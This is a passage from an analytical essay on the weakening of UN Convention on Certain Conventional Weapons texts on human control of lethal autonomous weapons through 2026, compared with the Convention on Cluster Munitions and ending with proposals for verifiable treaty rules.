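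Such an understanding can still be useful. American and Chinese officers who already want a person in charge can cite it to colleagues who don't, and diplomats can use it to start work on a written text. It puts more pressure on the United States than on China, because only an American official has described it in public. Either president's successor could drop it without announcing the change.

### How the Geneva text loosened

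The leading military powers all take part in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The CCW works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a CCW group of government experts worked on a text about lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS).

Drafts from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) changed human control from a condition of legality to a recommendation. A November 2024 draft would have banned the use of systems that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The December 2024 version, in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), has no separate ban of this kind. It describes such control as "needed" to comply with the law and lists measures by which states "should"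 ensure it.

| Text | What it contained | Effect on the roadside system |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | A ban on use without context-appropriate control | Illegal if 15 seconds is too little control |
| December 2025 | Such control "is needed", and states "should ensure" it | States should limit its targets, area, hours and number of attacks |
| September 2026, before the last day | Among other safeguards, people review targets that AI has selected before a strike | The officer should look at each vehicle |
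| September 2026, final report | No such review | She can miss most of them |

The list in the December draft was more useful than the phrase it explained because compliance was easier to check. People can disagree about whether an officer's control suits the context, but anyone who sees her orders can tell whether they limit the system to, for example, four hours and ten attacks. However, the draft let each state choose the numbers. It also recommended a way to deactivate the weapon "and/or" a self-destruct mechanism, so a state could follow the recommendation without giving a human a veto.

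On 3 September 2026 the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, removed another clause. In the December draft, it stated that countries "shall refrain" from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that they could not use lawfully. According to a United Nations transcript (2026), the chair explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but accepted it. Switzerland called the remaining text the minimum basis for going forward and warned against diluting it further.

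American and Russian diplomats weakened it further the next day by pushing through the removal of several safeguards at a closed meeting, according to 谭, whose article relays the Washington Post's account. These included requirements that weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, that states consider ethics when using them, and that people review AI-selected targets before a strike. Each of the two countries brought around ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes. The newspaper based its account on documents it had seen and on three people with knowledge of the talks.

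No government then blocked the report. The majority wanted an agreed text more than the United States and Russia did, and consensus gives the advantage to the states that mind failure least. If Gilligan's eleven states had to agree unanimously instead of voting, their pollution limit would be the strictest one the most reluctant state would accept.

Later drafts weakened the definition of an autonomous weapon less. Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) records that the July 2024 draft covered any weapon that, once activated, could "select and engage a target" without further human intervention. Later drafters restored the word "identify", so that a system had to identify, select and engage. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, some feared that this would narrow the definition. A government might claim that a person had already identified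 the targets by telling the system to look for tanks. The December draft closes this gap by stating that a system still counts as an autonomous weapon when a person sets its target parameters.

On the last day of the September session, the chair also stated for the record that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole definition. A United Nations transcript shows that the group considered but did not adopt definitions based on a weapon's purpose or main function. The chosen wording suits software well because it classes a drone that can attack alone as an autonomous weapon even if its owner promises to leave the approval setting on. It also covers the roadside system, even with an officer at the screen.

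States may have tolerated a wide definition because so little depended on it. Before the report's adoption, Türkiye said that it understood the references to human judgement and control as creating no new legal standard and not requiring constant control of a weapon. It also said that nothing in the report obliged anyone to share source code or training data. Türkiye joined the consensus but kept its own interpretation, much as the United States did over tear gas in 1975.

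Several of the draft's firmest clauses also repeat existing law. For example, the December text prohibits attacks on civilians with autonomous weapons, but attacking civilians is already illegal with any weapon. A country that already obeys the laws of war could accept those clauses without changing anything. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch nevertheless judged the final report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

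### Five days in November

The CCW's Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, had to decide whether to start those negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes what happened to the proposal that week.

| When | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
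| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Produce an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

A clear majority had supported the original proposal, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Saturday morning, the deadline, the prohibitions and the commitment to a binding text had all been removed. A protocol to the CCW binds the states that accept it, whereas an "instrument" could be a treaty or something non-binding, such as a declaration or a handbook.

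Løvold writes for a newsletter that openly favours a treaty, and his frustration shows. But JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition, and the sequence of drafts is informative whether or not one supports a treaty. The Russian delegation reportedly had no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. If so, Russia objected to the commitment itself, and no rewording could have satisfied it without removing the commitment. Russia agreed only after the majority had given up one term after another and little of substance remained in the text.

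The concessions kept the United States and Russia in the talks, which has some value if either government later changes its mind. Their participation also leaves each with a veto over whatever the talks produce.

The majority can pursue an agreement outside this forum. The UN General Assembly decides by vote, and in December 2024 it voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to support further talks on autonomous weapons. Willing states could also write their own treaty, as an earlier group did after a very similar failure in this forum.

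### Cluster munitions: firm terms without the great powers

Cluster munitions scatter dozens or hundreds of small bombs over a wide area. Many don't explode on landing, and some kill civilians years later. In November 2006 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) could not agree to negotiate a ban, so Norway invited other governments to negotiate one outside the CCW. They finished in May 2008.

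The Convention on Cluster Munitions bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of cluster munitions, and does not allow reservations. Lithuania left in March 2025, citing the threat from Russia, and later left the mine ban treaty for the same reason. Its departure from the cluster munitions convention left 111 parties. The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Ukraine have never joined.

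Like China's paper on autonomous weapons, the treaty lists five features that must all be present, but its list defines an exemption. A weapon is exempt if it contains fewer than ten small bombs, each of which weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and attack a single target, destroys itself electronically if it fails, and has a backup that deactivates it. Omitting any one of these features leaves the weapon banned, whereas omitting one from China's list puts a weapon outside the definition. Readers of a definition with several conditions therefore need to check first whether the conditions narrow the ban or the exemption.

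The treaty has changed what its members do. By the end of 2023 they had destroyed all of their declared stocks, nearly 1.5 million cluster munitions, including large stocks in Britain, France and Germany. Nobody has shown that a member has used the weapons since joining. The treaty leaves one practical gap by letting members fight alongside allies that use them. Without this exception, several NATO countries would have found it hard to join.

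The evidence that the Convention on Cluster Munitions influenced non-members is mixed. In June 2008, weeks after governments adopted the treaty, the US Defense Department decided that from the end of 2018 it would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1% of their bombs unexploded. American forces had last used cluster munitions on a large scale in Iraq in 2003, and the last American manufacturer announced in 2016 that it would stop making them. The timing suggests that the treaty had some influence, but the army also had less use for these weapons against insurgents, and accurate guided bombs were replacing them.

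The Defense Department dropped the 2018 deadline in November 2017, and the pressure failed when a large war came. Russia has used cluster munitions heavily in Ukraine since 2022, and Ukraine has used them too. The United States began sending Ukraine its old stocks in July 2023, and its allies in the treaty mostly said only that they would not do the same. The ban seems to have made these weapons embarrassing for governments that could manage without them, but to have had very little effect on those that thought they needed them.

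In 2011 the parties to the CCW considered a protocol looser than the 2008 treaty. It had American support and would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980. It might have bound several of the countries that stayed out of the 2008 treaty and removed a large part of their oldest and least reliable stocks. About 50 governments opposed it because it would have given legal cover to newer weapons that they had already banned, and the talks collapsed. Their opposition protected a clear rule, but it may have kept some old bombs from being destroyed. The resulting harm may have been considerable, since armies tend to use their old stocks in long wars, as the American shipments to Ukraine showed.

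The same states would stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated outside the CCW, and it would be harder to embarrass them for using the weapons. Unexploded bombs stay on the ground, where journalists can photograph them and experts can identify the model. But a drone that chose its own target leaves much the same wreckage as one whose pilot chose the target. Investigators might occasionally find a drone with no radio receiver, which nobody could have controlled in flight, but most drones have a receiver.

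Negotiators could reduce that problem by writing rules about targets as well as control. ICRC (2026), a working paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, recommends banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and limiting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. Investigators can usually establish what a weapon hit, and a warhead built to kill people on foot differs from one built to pierce armour. They would still have to show that no person had chosen the target. A treaty could require armies to keep sealed records of who approved each attack, open them after a suspicious attack, and treat refusal as a breach. Governments that would not promise in November to "negotiate" are unlikely to accept this requirement soon, but a smaller group could adopt it first and make it a condition of selling such weapons to anyone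 else.
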